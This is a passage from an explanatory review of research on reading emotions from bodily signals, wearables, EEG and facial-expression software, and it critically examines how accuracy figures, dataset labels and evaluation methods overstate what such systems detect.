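Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. A guess between anger and happiness based on heart rate would be right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. A guess between fear and happiness based on skin conductance responses would be right 52 percent of the time. Breathing rate does best, at 69 percent for anger and happiness, because it rose by 1.47 in anger and 0.47 in happiness. However, the anger figure comes from only five samples, 109 people in all, whose results differed enormously.

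Such differences between studies were common. About 83 percent of the variation in heart rate effects across fear studies, and 65 percent across anger studies, was beyond what chance would produce. Some of it depended on who took part. In the fear experiments, heart rates rose strongly in samples from the general public but hardly changed in student samples. The method of evoking the emotion, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little. Siegel and colleagues also estimated that, if journals had strongly favoured significant results, correcting for this would shrink the average effect by 26 percent for fear and 53 percent for sadness.

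They then looked for fingerprints made up of several signals at once. They trained a set of classifiers on the average bodily changes from 241 cases, each representing one emotion in one study, and tested how well these sorted unseen cases into the five emotions and neutral. The classifiers were right 76 times, or 31.5 percent of the time. Random guessing would be right 17 percent of the time, but labelling every case as anger would have scored 31.1 percent, because 75 of the 241 cases were anger. Of the 37 cases of fear, the classifiers labelled 11 as anger, eight as sadness and only four as fear.

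This part of the analysis is weaker evidence than the averages. Most of the studies had recorded only a few signals, so more than half of the values were missing, and the researchers filled them in with a method that streaming services use to predict film ratings. The classifiers worked from group averages, which could hide patterns that appear in individuals. Siegel and colleagues also had no independent measure of emotion, so they had to trust that each experiment had evoked the intended feeling. If some experiments had not, a real pattern would look weaker than it is.

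The psychologist Robert Levenson, defending fingerprints, has suggested that laboratory emotions may be too mild to produce the full pattern, and that researchers should also measure signals such as stomach activity. Siegel and colleagues could not test this because too few studies had recorded the less common signals.

Barrett, one of the paper's two senior authors, and her co-authors contrast the fingerprint hypothesis with what they call "our theory of constructed emotion". Their own hypothesis was hard to refute with these data because, by their account, it allows for finding no distinctive pattern or finding one, provided it is only a statistical average. They acknowledge that few of the studies varied the situation closely enough to test whether it causes the variation. The results are therefore stronger evidence against fingerprints than for constructed emotion.

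The averages Siegel and colleagues found do not depend on which theory the team favours. Earlier meta-analyses by other researchers also found large variation, and one, covering 22 studies, found little evidence that bodily changes were specific to particular emotions. Two of the earlier analyses did find some average differences between anger and fear, which Siegel and colleagues did not find in their larger set of studies.

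### Finer categories of emotion

The best-known review on the other side, psychologist Sylvia Kreibig's *Autonomic nervous system activity in emotion* (2010), covered 134 publications and concluded that bodily responses are considerably specific to emotions once researchers distinguish subtypes of each emotion. Siegel and colleagues reviewed many of the same kinds of experiment and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, mostly because the two reviews combined results differently.

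For each emotion, Kreibig looked for the direction of change that most studies shared. According to *Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation*, her pattern for anger includes a faster pulse, lower heart rate variability and higher diastolic blood pressure. Siegel and colleagues also found a faster pulse in anger, but they found it in fear, happiness and sadness too, so a faster pulse alone does not identify anger.

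Counting how many studies found a rise or a fall also ignores the size of the studies. Suppose heart rate rises slightly in six studies of 10 people each and does not change in four studies of 200 each. Most of the studies show a rise, although more than nine in ten participants were in studies that found none. Siegel and colleagues make this objection and add that Kreibig did not define numerically what counted as the typical response.

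Her point about subtypes is harder to dismiss. She proposed that heart rate rises in what she calls activated sadness and falls in another kind. If an analyst pools the two, the average change will be small and the studies will disagree, much as they do in Siegel and colleagues' data. There is also a reason to separate subtypes, since disgust at spoiled food and disgust at a mutilated body could plausibly call for different bodily preparations.

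Siegel and colleagues answer that dividing emotions more finely is still a search for fixed types. In their table, anger, fear and happiness all speed the heart, so if activated sadness does too, software that reads only the pulse cannot tell the four apart. A researcher who adds a new subtype whenever the heart rate contradicts the prediction can never be proved wrong, a risk like the one James Russell saw in display rules. To avoid this, researchers could define the subtypes first and then predict the heart rate in a new sample.

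### Patterns that do not carry over

Many single experiments appear to find a distinct bodily pattern for each emotion. Researchers record several signals from a few dozen people, train a classifier, and report that it separates fear from sadness or joy much better than chance. Siegel and colleagues describe two such experiments, published in 2010 and 2013, which used the same film clips and music. Both found patterns that distinguished the emotions, but the patterns differed between the two experiments.

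The clips were the same, so the films cannot explain the mismatch. One likely cause is the small samples. With a dozen signals and 40 or 50 people, some combination of signals will separate the emotions by chance, and a different combination will do so in the next group. People's bodies also respond differently, so two small groups can have different averages even if the researchers follow the same procedure.

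A third explanation is that the pattern is an average that matches no actual episode of the emotion. Suppose one frightened person's pulse rises, another sweats, and a third breathes faster. A classifier may learn to associate fear with a moderate rise in all three signals. This could be enough to distinguish these people from calm ones, although none of them shows the pattern. Siegel and colleagues compare such a pattern to the average American family of 3.13 people. If the next group of frightened people includes more who sweat, the average will change.

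The experiments also give the classifier an easy task. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* points out that researchers usually start with the emotion categories and choose clips that separate them as well as possible. They then tell the classifier which category each recording belongs to. Siegel and colleagues left the labels out and had an algorithm group their data by similarity alone. The match between the groups and the emotion labels was about 0.07, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

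### Arousal

In Siegel and colleagues' table, skin conductance responses rose by 0.45 to 0.61 in every emotion but by only 0.15 in the neutral condition, as one would expect if the signal followed arousal and not the kind of emotion. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* similarly summarises earlier research as linking skin conductance and pupil dilation to arousal, and heart rate and facial muscle activity more closely to valence. The claim about heart rate is hard to reconcile with its near-identical rises in happiness and sadness, though it may hold in some kinds of experiment.

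Measuring arousal is useful for some purposes. A film studio could use jumps in an audience's skin conductance to find the scenes that probably gripped them, but it would still have to ask whether they enjoyed those scenes. A slammed door in the lobby can also cause a jump, so even inferring emotional arousal from skin conductance requires some knowledge of what was happening.

### Smartwatches and people's own reports

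Siegel and colleagues left out studies of daily life, where the signals have many more causes and researchers don't induce the emotions. Consumer devices have made such studies much easier. Smartwatches usually include a "stress" score, and some employers provide wearables to their employees.

*Factors Associated with Wearable-Derived Physiological Stress Indicators Among Clinical Nurses* describes the stress score on a popular wristband, the Garmin Vivosmart 4. The band shines light into the skin and detects the heartbeat from changes in blood flow. Every three minutes, an algorithm from the Finnish company Firstbeat uses heart rate variability to estimate the balance between the sympathetic and parasympathetic branches of the nervous system, and expresses it as a number from 0 to 100. The algorithm gives no score while the wearer is moving, to avoid counting exercise as stress. As a result,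 someone rushing to a meeting because she is late may have no score.

Siepe and colleagues compared this band's readings with the reports of 781 students in the Netherlands, who wore it for three months. The students answered short questionnaires on their phones four times a day, plus one each Sunday, for up to 352 answers each. The researchers estimated whether each student's readings rose and fell with their own answers. Comparing people with themselves addresses the objection that Witkower and colleagues raised about studies of faces.

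The band's sleep measurements agreed well with the students' own reports, and its tiredness measurements agreed less well. For stress, most students showed a very weak association or none. The researchers had excluded applicants with moderate or severe depression and several other conditions, so the students may have reported less extreme stress than the general population, which would weaken any correlation. Careless answers or a loose wristband can't fully explain the weak stress results, because the same students, wearing the same band and answering the same questionnaires, produced good results for sleep.

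The mismatch between watch scores and self-reports may come partly from the word "stress". A student who lies awake over an exam will call herself stressed even if her pulse is slow, and a student at a party may have a high score while enjoying herself. Siepe and colleagues raise both this difference in meaning and problems of measurement. A colleague of Siepe's, quoted on the University of Marburg's *New publication about EMA* page, says that the watch cannot tell whether a person is stressed or excited in a positive sense. Leiden University (2025) quotes one of the researchers saying that the wearable data are "clearly not an objective measure of what we perceive as stress".

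Other research on the Garmin score supports this reading. *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*, a review of stress measurement in college students, includes a study in which higher scores were associated with positive moods of moderate and high intensity, but not with the unpleasant, highly activated moods that most people would call stress. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025), plain heart rate had the strongest association with self-reported stress and the Garmin score added only marginally to the prediction, so converting the pulse into a "stress" score had made it less informative about how stressed people felt.

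Part of the problem may be the hardware. *Real-Time Stress Experiences and Physiological and Psychological Responses Among LGBTQ+ Young Adults* notes that chest electrodes measure heart rate variability more accurately than a wristband does. But better electrodes would still not show whether arousal came from a pleasant or an unpleasant situation. Tutunji et al. (2023) argue that wearable sensors have real potential for monitoring stress, but they also found that the arousal these sensors detect can come from either kind of situation. They recommend comparing each reading with the person's own usual values.

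Studies of health workers give mixed results. *Wearable Technologies for Detecting Burnout and Well-Being in Health Care Professionals* reviews several of them:

| Participants | Sensor data | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 nurses, 10 weeks | Fitbit heart rate and sleep | Anxiety questionnaire | No relationship |
| 20 surgeons and surgical residents | Stress score from a chest patch | Anxiety before and after operating | No correlation |
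| 83 medical students | Heart rate and its variability, at rest and in an exam | Stress questionnaire | Related |
| 775 medical residents, 14 months | Fitbit steps and sleep | Depressive symptoms | Time in bed and step patterns differed in those who got worse |

Some of the negative results are stronger evidence than others. If each person contributes one pair of values, a correlation has to exceed about .44 to be statistically significant among 20 people, but only about .19 among 113. The smaller study of surgeons could therefore easily have missed a moderate relationship, while the larger study of nurses would probably have detected one. The positive results came from exams, which are a strong and clearly timed source of stress, and from residents' steps and sleep, behaviours that a wristband measures fairly directly.

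The setting may also change what a fast pulse means from one day to the next. *The Moderating Effect of Atypical Events*, a 2025 daily diary study of medical residents in an intensive care unit, cites several earlier studies as having established that physiological signals are markers of emotion and stress, but it examines whether unusual events alter the relationship between heart rate and stress. If they do, a hospital would need to know what happened on a shift before it could interpret the residents' heart rates.

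### How small datasets produce high scores

These weak associations are surprising given the accuracy figures engineers publish. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* lists a study of 32 people in which a smartwatch system classified stress with up to 94 percent accuracy from heart signals and 100 percent from skin conductance. In another study, 30 people solved Sudoku puzzles in noisy, monitored and comforting conditions, and the system reached 95 to 99 percent accuracy.

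Each participant in these studies supplied three stress ratings, for a total of 96 in the first study and 90 in the second. Researchers can cut the long recordings into thousands of short segments, each labelled with the rating for its session. This gives a neural network plenty of data but adds no new observations of stress.

For the public dataset DEAP, 32 people each watched 40 one-minute music videos while researchers recorded their EEG and other signals. The participants rated how they felt after each video, giving 1,280 ratings. If researchers cut each recording into one-second segments, they have 76,800 examples. If they then shuffle these and keep a fifth for testing, on average 48 seconds of each recording go into training and the other 12 go into the test, with the same label. A network can score well by matching test segments to training segments from the same recording, which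 is much easier than recognising the emotion.

WESAD's 15 participants wore sensors while they rested, watched funny clips, and gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of a panel. Each person's stress data therefore come from one continuous period in which they were also talking. A network that detects speech from the breathing signal would identify most of the "stress" correctly.

*Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) calls this kind of random mixing "fundamentally flawed" for clinical uses of EEG. Brain signals differ so much between people that a network can recognise the individual, so random mixing does not show how the network would perform on someone new. The alternative is to train on all the participants but one, test on the person left out, and repeat for everyone.

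Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, cite a study in which accuracy on DEAP ranged from roughly 50 to 90 percent depending only on how the researchers divided the data. For a choice between two classes of equal size, 50 percent is no better than guessing. Researchers have not settled on a standard evaluation method. *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2025) reviewed 216 papers and found that they varied widely in which datasets they used, how they divided them and how they defined the correct answer. Two 2024 articles on SEED, another popular EEG dataset, both claimed to test on unseen people, but one held out a single person and the other a fifth of the data, so their scores are hard to compare.

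### New people and new videos

Testing on unseen people is still not enough on some datasets, according to Xu and Plataniotis. SEED contains recordings of 15 people watching 15 film clips, and its designers labelled each clip positive, neutral or negative. Two recent systems reached 97.7 and 92.4 percent on it. But the unseen person in the test has watched the same clips as the people in training, so a network that identifies the clip from the recording can give the right label without recognizing the person's emotion.

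Xu and Plataniotis tested whether three published EEG systems learn to distinguish individual clips, using FACED, a dataset of 123 people who watched 28 clips. In one version of the task, the systems had to classify 24 of the clips as positive or negative. Xu and Plataniotis then trained a simple classifier to identify the clip from each system's internal representation of the EEG. Guessing would be right 4 percent of the time, or 8 percent with only the information that the clip was positive or negative. The classifier was right 27, 38 and 59 percent of the time for the three systems.

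They then tested the systems on new people watching clips that were also absent from the training data. As a control, they repeated the test after shuffling the training labels, so that there was nothing about emotion to learn. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the two-way task, always for people who were not in the training data.

| System | Clips seen in training | New clips | New clips, shuffled labels |
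|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 72 | 60 | 62 |
| MSHCL | 76 | 74 | 58 |
| DAEST | 82 | 61 | 60 |

The last column should be close to 50, but it is higher because the published programs go through the training data many times and keep the version that does best on the test data, so some of the score is luck. Compared with this more realistic baseline, CLISA and DAEST had learned almost nothing that applied to new clips, although DAEST was the best of the three on familiar ones.

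After correcting for this effect, Xu and Plataniotis found that the systems lost between 2 and 44 percentage points across all tests. DAEST lost the most, on the nine-emotion version of FACED. On SEED, the two systems they could test lost about 12 points each. These figures probably understate the problem, because an earlier stage of each system had been trained on all the clips, including those meant to be new to it.

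MSHCL kept nearly all of its accuracy on the two-way task, so EEG can carry some information about pleasant and unpleasant films that holds for new viewers and new films. The correct answers were the labels that the designers had given the films, so its 74 percent accuracy is the rate at which it identified whether a film was meant to be pleasant or unpleasant, whatever the viewer thought of it.

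## Tests of how accurately the software reads emotion

Most accuracy figures for face-reading software have the same limitation as the 74 percent that MSHCL scored on new film clips. They measure how often the software's output matched the label someone had given a picture or video. A buyer is likely to take "90 percent accurate" to mean that the software is right about what the person on camera feels nine times in ten, but researchers have measured that much less often. The difference between the two rates depends on who chose the labels and what information they had.

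### Labels from search engines and annotators

FER2013, a dataset of small greyscale face images, was first used in a machine-learning contest. *Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes how its two creators combined 184 emotional keywords, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age or ethnicity. They ran nearly 600 of these phrases through Google's image search and kept the first 1,000 results for each. Software found the faces, and human checkers removed pictures that seemed mislabelled. The contest's organisers then sorted the keywords into seven categories, so a picture found with "enraged" became an example of anger. The labels on the 35,887 images therefore depend on which pictures a search engine associated with a word and which of those the checkers accepted, and nobody asked the people pictured what they felt.

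Goodfellow estimated that people choose the labelled category for FER2013 pictures about 65 percent of the time. He also collected 1,500 pictures of laboratory colleagues acting out the seven expressions, and observers identified the intended expression in only 68 percent of them. The winning network in the contest matched 71 percent of the FER2013 labels, and *Facial Expression Recognition with Deep Learning* (2020) cites a later combination of networks that reached 75.2 percent.

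The networks had an advantage over people in predicting the labels, because they had trained on thousands of images labelled by the same procedure. Their results therefore do not show that the software had overtaken people at recognising emotion. A network that learned only in its final layer still matched 60 percent of the labels, so fairly crude visual patterns seem to be enough to match most of them. A program that always answered "happy" would match 25 percent.

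OpenFace 3.0 was trained to name emotions on AffectNet, a collection of face images with labels chosen by people. Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) searched the web with 1,250 phrases in six languages and found over a million images of faces. They hired 12 annotators at the University of Denver, trained them in three sessions, and had them label about 450,000 of the images.

The search phrases were a poor guide to how annotators labelled the faces. Annotators labelled 12 percent of the images from searches for anger as angry and 30 percent as happy. They labelled less than 3 percent of the images from searches for disgust as disgusted. The people who cleaned FER2013 presumably faced similar results, and its labels depend heavily on how strict those checkers were.

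The annotators could choose one of eight expressions (the six familiar ones, contempt and neutral) or mark the image as "none", "uncertain" or not a face. They used "none" for people who looked bored, tired, confused, ashamed or focused, among other things, and applied it to more than 35,000 images, more than they labelled as anger. A classifier limited to the eight expressions has no correct label for those faces, including that of the woman at her desk if she is concentrating.

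For each face, the annotators also recorded valence and arousal by picking a point on a chart. The annotation program warned them if the point fell outside the region the researchers had set for the chosen emotion. An annotator who labeled a face happy and then rated it unpleasant would see the warning, though she could keep the rating. The two kinds of label are therefore not independent, and a network that predicts both consistently may have learned a rule the researchers built into the program.

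### How far annotators agree

Mollahosseini and colleagues could afford only one annotator for most images, but two people independently labelled 36,000 of them. They chose the same category for 60.7 percent. When one annotator called a face happy, the other agreed 80 percent of the time. When one called a face fearful, the other agreed 61 percent of the time and chose surprise 15 percent. Agreement on "none" was below 10 percent. The annotators' ratings correlated at .82 for valence and .57 for arousal.

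This sets a rough limit on how well any software can score. Suppose that each image has a consensus word, that each annotator picks it with probability *p*, and that two annotators who both miss it rarely make the same mistake. Then

agreement between two annotators ≈ p², so p ≈ √0.607 ≈ 0.78

Software that always gave the consensus label would match a single annotator's label on about 78 percent of images. To score higher, it would have to predict when that annotator would disagree with the consensus.

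The twice-labelled images became AffectNet's test set, so Mollahosseini and colleagues had to settle the disagreements. If one of the two annotators had chosen the emotion in the search phrase, the researchers used that label, which happened in 29.5 percent of the disputed cases. For the rest, about 28 percent of all the test images, they picked one of the two labels at random. Software that gives one of these images a different label has not necessarily made a meaningful error.

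### Posed faces in "natural" datasets

Engineers describe FER2013 and AffectNet as "in the wild", in contrast to laboratory collections in which people pose on request. The phrase refers to varied lighting, backgrounds and camera angles. It does not guarantee that the expressions were spontaneous, since people also pose for photographs that end up on the web. Mollahosseini and colleagues tried to exclude the most stiffly posed photographs by filtering out popular stock-photo sites.

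In *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, Khan and Stinson (2025) examined 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, a smaller collection of web photographs. They judged 46.5 percent of the AffectNet sample and 35.3 percent of the RAF-DB sample to be posed.

These percentages depend on how Khan and Stinson recognised a pose. They counted a smile as posed if the lip corners rose and the lips parted but the cheeks did not lift. This rule will misjudge some smiles, since people can lift their cheeks on request and happy people often smile without lifting them. For other faces, they looked for recognisable film or television actors, plain single-colour backgrounds, and a direct gaze combined with studio-like lighting. Those signs identify professional photographs fairly well but would miss someone pulling a face for a friend's phone. They also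 sampled equal numbers of faces for each emotion, although happy faces dominate both datasets, so the percentages describe their samples better than the full datasets.

Even a much smaller share of posed faces would affect accuracy scores, because part of each score would come from expressions that people made for a camera. Khan and Stinson also found racial differences in the errors of models trained on the two datasets. They urge engineers to adopt Fridlund's view of the face, so that software would detect the signals people mean to send. They consider this approach better suited to communication tools than to security.

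In one search of published models that used no extra training data, the best matched 66 percent of labels on AffectNet and 89 percent on RAF-DB. The difference is probably partly due to how the images were labelled. Several people labelled each RAF-DB image and the dataset records their most common choice, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, while nearly every AffectNet label is one person's opinion.

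### Commercial products on posed and spontaneous faces

Around 2020, researchers tested several commercial products on faces from many databases. The programs have since changed or left the market, so the results are best treated as historical, but no other tests compare so many products or databases under the same conditions.

Vendors could already point to high scores on photographs of standard poses. *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier tests in which FaceReader matched 89 percent of the labels, Facet 97 percent, and Affectiva's Affdex 73 percent. *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* likewise reports that FaceReader beat human raters on standardized faces, though the raters beat Microsoft's Azure and Face++. The scores depended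 on the poses. When another team tested a forerunner of Facet on subtle expressions instead of intense ones, its match rate fell from 89 to 21 percent, while human observers' rate fell only from 88 to 79 percent.

Dupré and colleagues tested eight products on 937 short videos. About half showed people posing the six familiar emotions on instruction. The others showed students whose faces moved while they watched a ten-minute reel of film and television scenes. Fourteen observers labelled the same videos and chose the same emotion as the database 72 percent of the time. The products' accuracy ranged from 48 percent for CrowdEmotion's to 62 percent for Facet, with Microsoft's at 53 percent and Affectiva's at 50 percent. The two most accurate products came close to the observers on posed faces. Accuracy was consistently lower on spontaneous faces.

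The researchers who built the database labelled the spontaneous videos themselves, picking out the moments when a student seemed to show an emotion and judging which one it was. They labelled 196 of the 470 videos "happiness" and three "anger". A program that always answered "happiness" would have matched 42 percent of the labels. With only three examples of anger, the test provides almost no evidence of how well the products recognise anger that isn't posed.

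*Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions* (Krumhuber, Küster and colleagues, 2020) tested only Facet, but on 3,812 videos. Facet's output matched the labeled emotion for 70 percent of the posed videos and 45 percent of the spontaneous ones.

| Test material | Origin of the "correct" answer | Software | Human observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FER2013 web photographs | Search keyword, after a human check | 71% (2013), later 75% | 65% |
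| Dupré and colleagues, 937 posed and spontaneous videos | Instruction to the poser, or the database makers' judgment | 48–62% | 72% |
| Krumhuber and colleagues, 162 selected videos | Database label | 65% | 65% |
| Krumhuber and colleagues, 1,624 posed videos | Database label | 70% | not tested |
| Krumhuber and colleagues, 2,188 spontaneous videos | Database label | 45% | not tested |

The individual databases differed even more than the averages did. Facet matched 97 percent of the labels in two collections of posed expressions but 26 percent in DynEmo, a French collection of spontaneous ones. In DynEmo and two other spontaneous collections, it often classified faces labelled surprised or afraid as happy, perhaps because the people were smiling. Krumhuber and colleagues also calculated how closely each face matched the textbook pattern of action units for its emotion. Posed faces matched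 it better, and Facet returned the expected label more often when the match was closer.

The human observers had a similar difficulty. They recognised intense expressions more often, and the more natural they found an expression, the less often they gave the expected answer. The expressions that produce the highest scores are therefore the least like those a camera in a shop or an office would record.

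Poor picture quality may explain some of the gap. In the spontaneous videos the face was generally smaller and the head moved more, and both tilting and moving the head lowered Facet's accuracy. Better tracking, which later products have, should recover some of that loss, but it would not help with faces that do not match the textbook pattern. *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases* (Kim, Bian and Krumhuber, 2025) still puts the usual accuracy range on spontaneous faces at 50 to 70 percent for software and 15 to 65 percent for human observers. Software can thus do as well as people on this material, partly because human accuracy is so low.

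### More images with the same labels

Engineers usually respond to a low score by collecting more images or training a larger network. How far either helps in judging what people feel depends on the labels. For a yes-or-no judgment such as "angry or not", if the software's mistakes are unrelated to the annotators', then

match with feelings = a × v + (1 − a) × (1 − v)

Here *a* is how often the software matches the label, and *v* is how often the label matches the feeling. The second product counts the cases in which the software is right by luck because it disagrees with a wrong label.

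Suppose, for illustration, that the labels are right about the feeling 60 percent of the time. Software that matches 70 percent of the labels is then right about the feeling 54 percent of the time. A larger network that matches 90 percent of the labels is right 58 percent of the time, and one that matches all of them is right 60 percent of the time. Better labels would improve accuracy more than a larger network would. If the labels were right 80 percent of the time, the original software, with its 70 percent match, would be right about the feeling 62 percent of the time.

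The formula is too pessimistic about random errors. If a tired annotator occasionally clicks on "sad" instead of "neutral", a network trained on hundreds of thousands of images will still learn the usual answer. More data can therefore make software better than any single annotator at predicting what most annotators would say. Errors that most annotators share do not average out. If most of them call people who are squinting at a bright screen angry, a network trained on ten times as many images will learn to do so more consistently.

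In *Revisiting Emotions Representation for Recognition in the Wild*, Cardia Neto, Ferrari and Berretti (2026) criticize the practice of giving each face a single emotion label, which they compare to making someone call a cyan object either green or blue. They consider the usual accuracy scores flawed for the same reason, and propose describing each face as a mixture of emotions.

Their method starts from the valence and arousal that an AffectNet annotator recorded for a face. It adds an estimate of dominance, or how much in control the person seems, because anger and disgust are hard to separate without it. It then compares these three values with the typical values for each emotion word, taken from earlier research by James Russell and colleagues:

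share of emotion k = fit of the face to emotion k / sum of the fits to all emotions

A face might be labelled as mostly surprise with some fear. This is more informative than forcing two annotators who disagree into one answer, and it would suit the many faces that observers find ambiguous. But the calculation uses only what the annotator recorded, and the estimate of dominance depends on the original emotion label. To check the mixtures, Cardia Neto and colleagues asked other people to set sliders for how strongly they perceived each emotion in a face. The mixtures describe what observers see better than single labels do, but they do not show what the person in the photograph felt.

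Tests of models that process images and text together have the same difficulty, because they also need a correct answer to compare with. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, such a model's descriptions were closer to those of human observers than to the participants' own accounts. A better model could match the observers more closely without matching the participants any better. The model's explanation of its answer does not help much, because a reader can check whether the mouth in the picture is uneven but not whether the person felt contempt.

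### Drivers who looked neutral

Some researchers have compared the software's readings with what people reported feeling. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a moving simulator that reproduced a real test drive. The car steered itself round a bend and stopped at a stop sign, either gently or abruptly, and in some runs a pedestrian was crossing the road. Participants turned a knob throughout the ride to rate their comfort from 0 to 10. They were least comfortable on average when the car drove abruptly towards the pedestrian, so the researchers analysed their faces in that condition, which each person went through twice.

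The researchers used a network with some of the best published scores on face datasets. It gave usable results for 24 people, after the researchers excluded those with inconsistent comfort ratings and those whose faces the software could not read reliably because of glasses, a lowered gaze or skin tone. For 15 of the 24, the network returned "neutral" throughout. Of the other nine, it classified eight as happy at some point and four as surprised. Fear was never the leading emotion. Over all the frames, "neutral" received 92 percent of the network's total confidence and fear 0.2 percent. The network sometimes mistakes fear for sadness or surprise, but fear, sadness and surprise together received only about 3 percent.

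Van Elburg's team then watched the recordings and found no visible reaction that the network had missed. The software had described the faces correctly. Most of them showed no sign of discomfort, so a more accurate network would also have returned "neutral" for them.

The study is limited as evidence about fear because the knob measured comfort, the danger was simulated, and many participants said they had enjoyed the ride. Real near misses would probably produce more expressions. But a carmaker that wants to know whether passengers feel safe is mostly interested in ordinary unease, and it could easily mistake "neutral" for calm. In an earlier simulator study that van Elburg and colleagues cite, the software classified 94 percent of about 31,000 images of passengers in critical situations as neutral and none as afraid.

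The team also tried a second network, which had leading scores on several public datasets but labelled every face in the simulator recordings as neutral. When the researchers pulled exaggerated faces at a webcam, it labelled those as neutral too.

### Sad films and still faces

Choi and colleagues found a correlation of .43 between felt and displayed joy in their Korean viewers, but only .14 for sadness. They also had an experienced rater score 94 still frames from the recordings. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the software and the rater agreed at .94 for joy and about .70 for the other expressions. These statistics are not directly comparable with the correlations, but the software clearly agreed much more closely with the rater than with the viewers' own reports.

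Viewers reported that the sad films made them sad, with a median rating of 7.3 on a scale from 0 to 9. Yet the software's median score for negative expressions during those films was about 0.5 on its scale of 0 to 100, almost the same as during neutral clips. During the joyful clips, its median score for joy was about 22.

Two features of the experiment may have kept the correlation for sadness low. Most viewers gave high ratings and most faces hardly moved, so there was little variation to correlate. Viewers also watched a whole series of clips before rating them from screenshots, and may have misremembered some of their feelings. But they sat alone and had been told to let their emotions come naturally, so they had little reason to hide them.

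Choi and colleagues conclude that the software can be an objective complement to self-report. Their data support using it to compare clips, but not to identify which viewers felt saddest. Faces were clearly more positive during comedy and somewhat more negative during clips that made people anxious. Even for joy, however, a correlation of .43 leaves most of the variation between viewers unexplained.

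### Robots that missed their own errors

A robot that could tell from a user's face that it had said something wrong could apologise or explain. Earlier attempts to build one mostly relied on outside observers to judge when a mistake had occurred, or counted every error that the researchers had planned. *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (Janssens, De Bock and colleagues, 2025) used a better standard, the users' own judgement. Forty people each held six conversations about recipes with a robot head, which sometimes interrupted, gave too much or too little information, or made an irrelevant remark. After each exchange, the user pressed a button to show whether the robot had made a mistake.

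This produced about 2,600 video clips, 27 percent of which users had marked as mistakes. The researchers trained several models to identify the mistakes from the user's face. They measured the chance that a model would score a randomly chosen mistake higher than a randomly chosen clip without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model scored 0.48.

To find out whether the models were at fault, Janssens and colleagues tried an easier task. They collected 139 short clips from an online library of animated images, all showing people who looked either unmistakably confused or neutral. A model with the same basic design scored 0.78. That figure is imprecise because the test used only about 28 of the clips, and the model's accuracy of 70 percent was no better than always answering "confused". Still, the score suggests that the design could detect confusion in faces that the researchers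 had chosen because they looked confused.

The researchers then showed 17 people 20 silent clips from the robot conversations, each covering a single exchange, and asked them to judge whether a mistake had occurred. The observers were right 56 percent of the time, but would have been right 70 percent of the time by answering "no mistake" to every clip. They recognised half of the real mistakes, and their answers agreed with one another no more than random answers would have. If the faces had contained an obvious signal that the model was too weak to detect, the observers should have done better.

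Someone can notice an irrelevant remark without minding it, so pressing the button did not necessarily mean that a user felt an emotion. Users may also have had less reason to react because they knew they could soon use the button to complain. The robot never responded to their expressions, whereas a person who frowns at a colleague usually expects the frown to have some effect. Janssens and colleagues ask whether people show confusion to robots as they do to one another.

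### Adding context and personal calibration

One reply to these results is that the tests withhold information people normally use. Dupré and colleagues argue that software needs to consider the surroundings and the social situation, because the same expression can mean different things in different settings. Le Mau and colleagues' study supports this, since observers judged actors' portrayals largely by the situations that accompanied them.

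In the driving study, Van Elburg and colleagues tested this idea directly. They trained a network to predict each moment's comfort rating from the preceding five seconds of data on the car's acceleration, the participant's skin conductance, or both. They counted a prediction as correct if it fell within one to two points of the rating.

| Information used | Average error on test data (0–10 scale) | Correct predictions |
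|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 1.66 | 56% |
| Car's acceleration | 1.33 | 63% |
| Both | 1.35 | 65% |

The network predicted the ratings better from the car's movements than from the passenger's skin conductance, a measure of sweating, and adding skin conductance to the car's movements hardly helped. For participants whose data were not used in training, the predictions from acceleration also followed the ratings more closely than those from skin conductance.

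This is evidence that context can help a great deal, but context may also make the sensor on the person unnecessary. A car already records how hard it brakes, and a robot's transcript could reveal an irrelevant remark without a camera. To justify the camera, a developer would have to show that the face improves the prediction once the software knows the situation. The driving study did not test the two together.

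Van Elburg and colleagues acknowledge that every participant experienced the same few recorded drives, so the network was trained and tested on the same accelerations. It may have learned how people usually rate the moment before the stop sign on that road. Only a test on new roads could show whether it had learned anything general about braking and comfort.

Calibrating the software to each person addresses a different source of error. Choi and colleagues had to drop seven people because the software kept mistaking permanent features of their faces for emotions. It read the shape of someone's eyebrows, or makeup, as a raised inner brow and so as sadness, naturally large eyes as fear, and the shape of the lips as disgust. Calibrating it to each person's face at rest could correct for this. Krumhuber and colleagues ran Facet without calibration, so it might have scored higher with it.

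The strongest evidence for calibration comes from Wu and colleagues, who put vibration sensors under a walkway. Ten minutes of a person's own data made the estimates clearly more accurate, although the same music played during training and testing. None of the studies described here provides comparable evidence for the face. Calibration also needs the person's cooperation, because the software has to learn from correct answers, and for feelings that means asking the person repeatedly.

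Some databases record what participants said they felt, but on a small scale. Kim and colleagues review several, including DynEmo, with 358 people. Engineers could train software on those reports instead of on observers' guesses. The software would then learn how facial expressions relate to feelings, including how often the two do not match. Even with perfect labels, though, it could not detect emotion from the faces of the 15 people who looked neutral while a simulated car headed toward a pedestrian.

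## Audits of how results differ between groups of people

An accuracy figure is an average over everyone in the test, so software can score well overall and still work badly for some people. In van Elburg and colleagues' driving study, for example, skin tone was one reason the network could not read some faces reliably. Auditors look for such differences by comparing the software's output for people from different groups who show the same expression.

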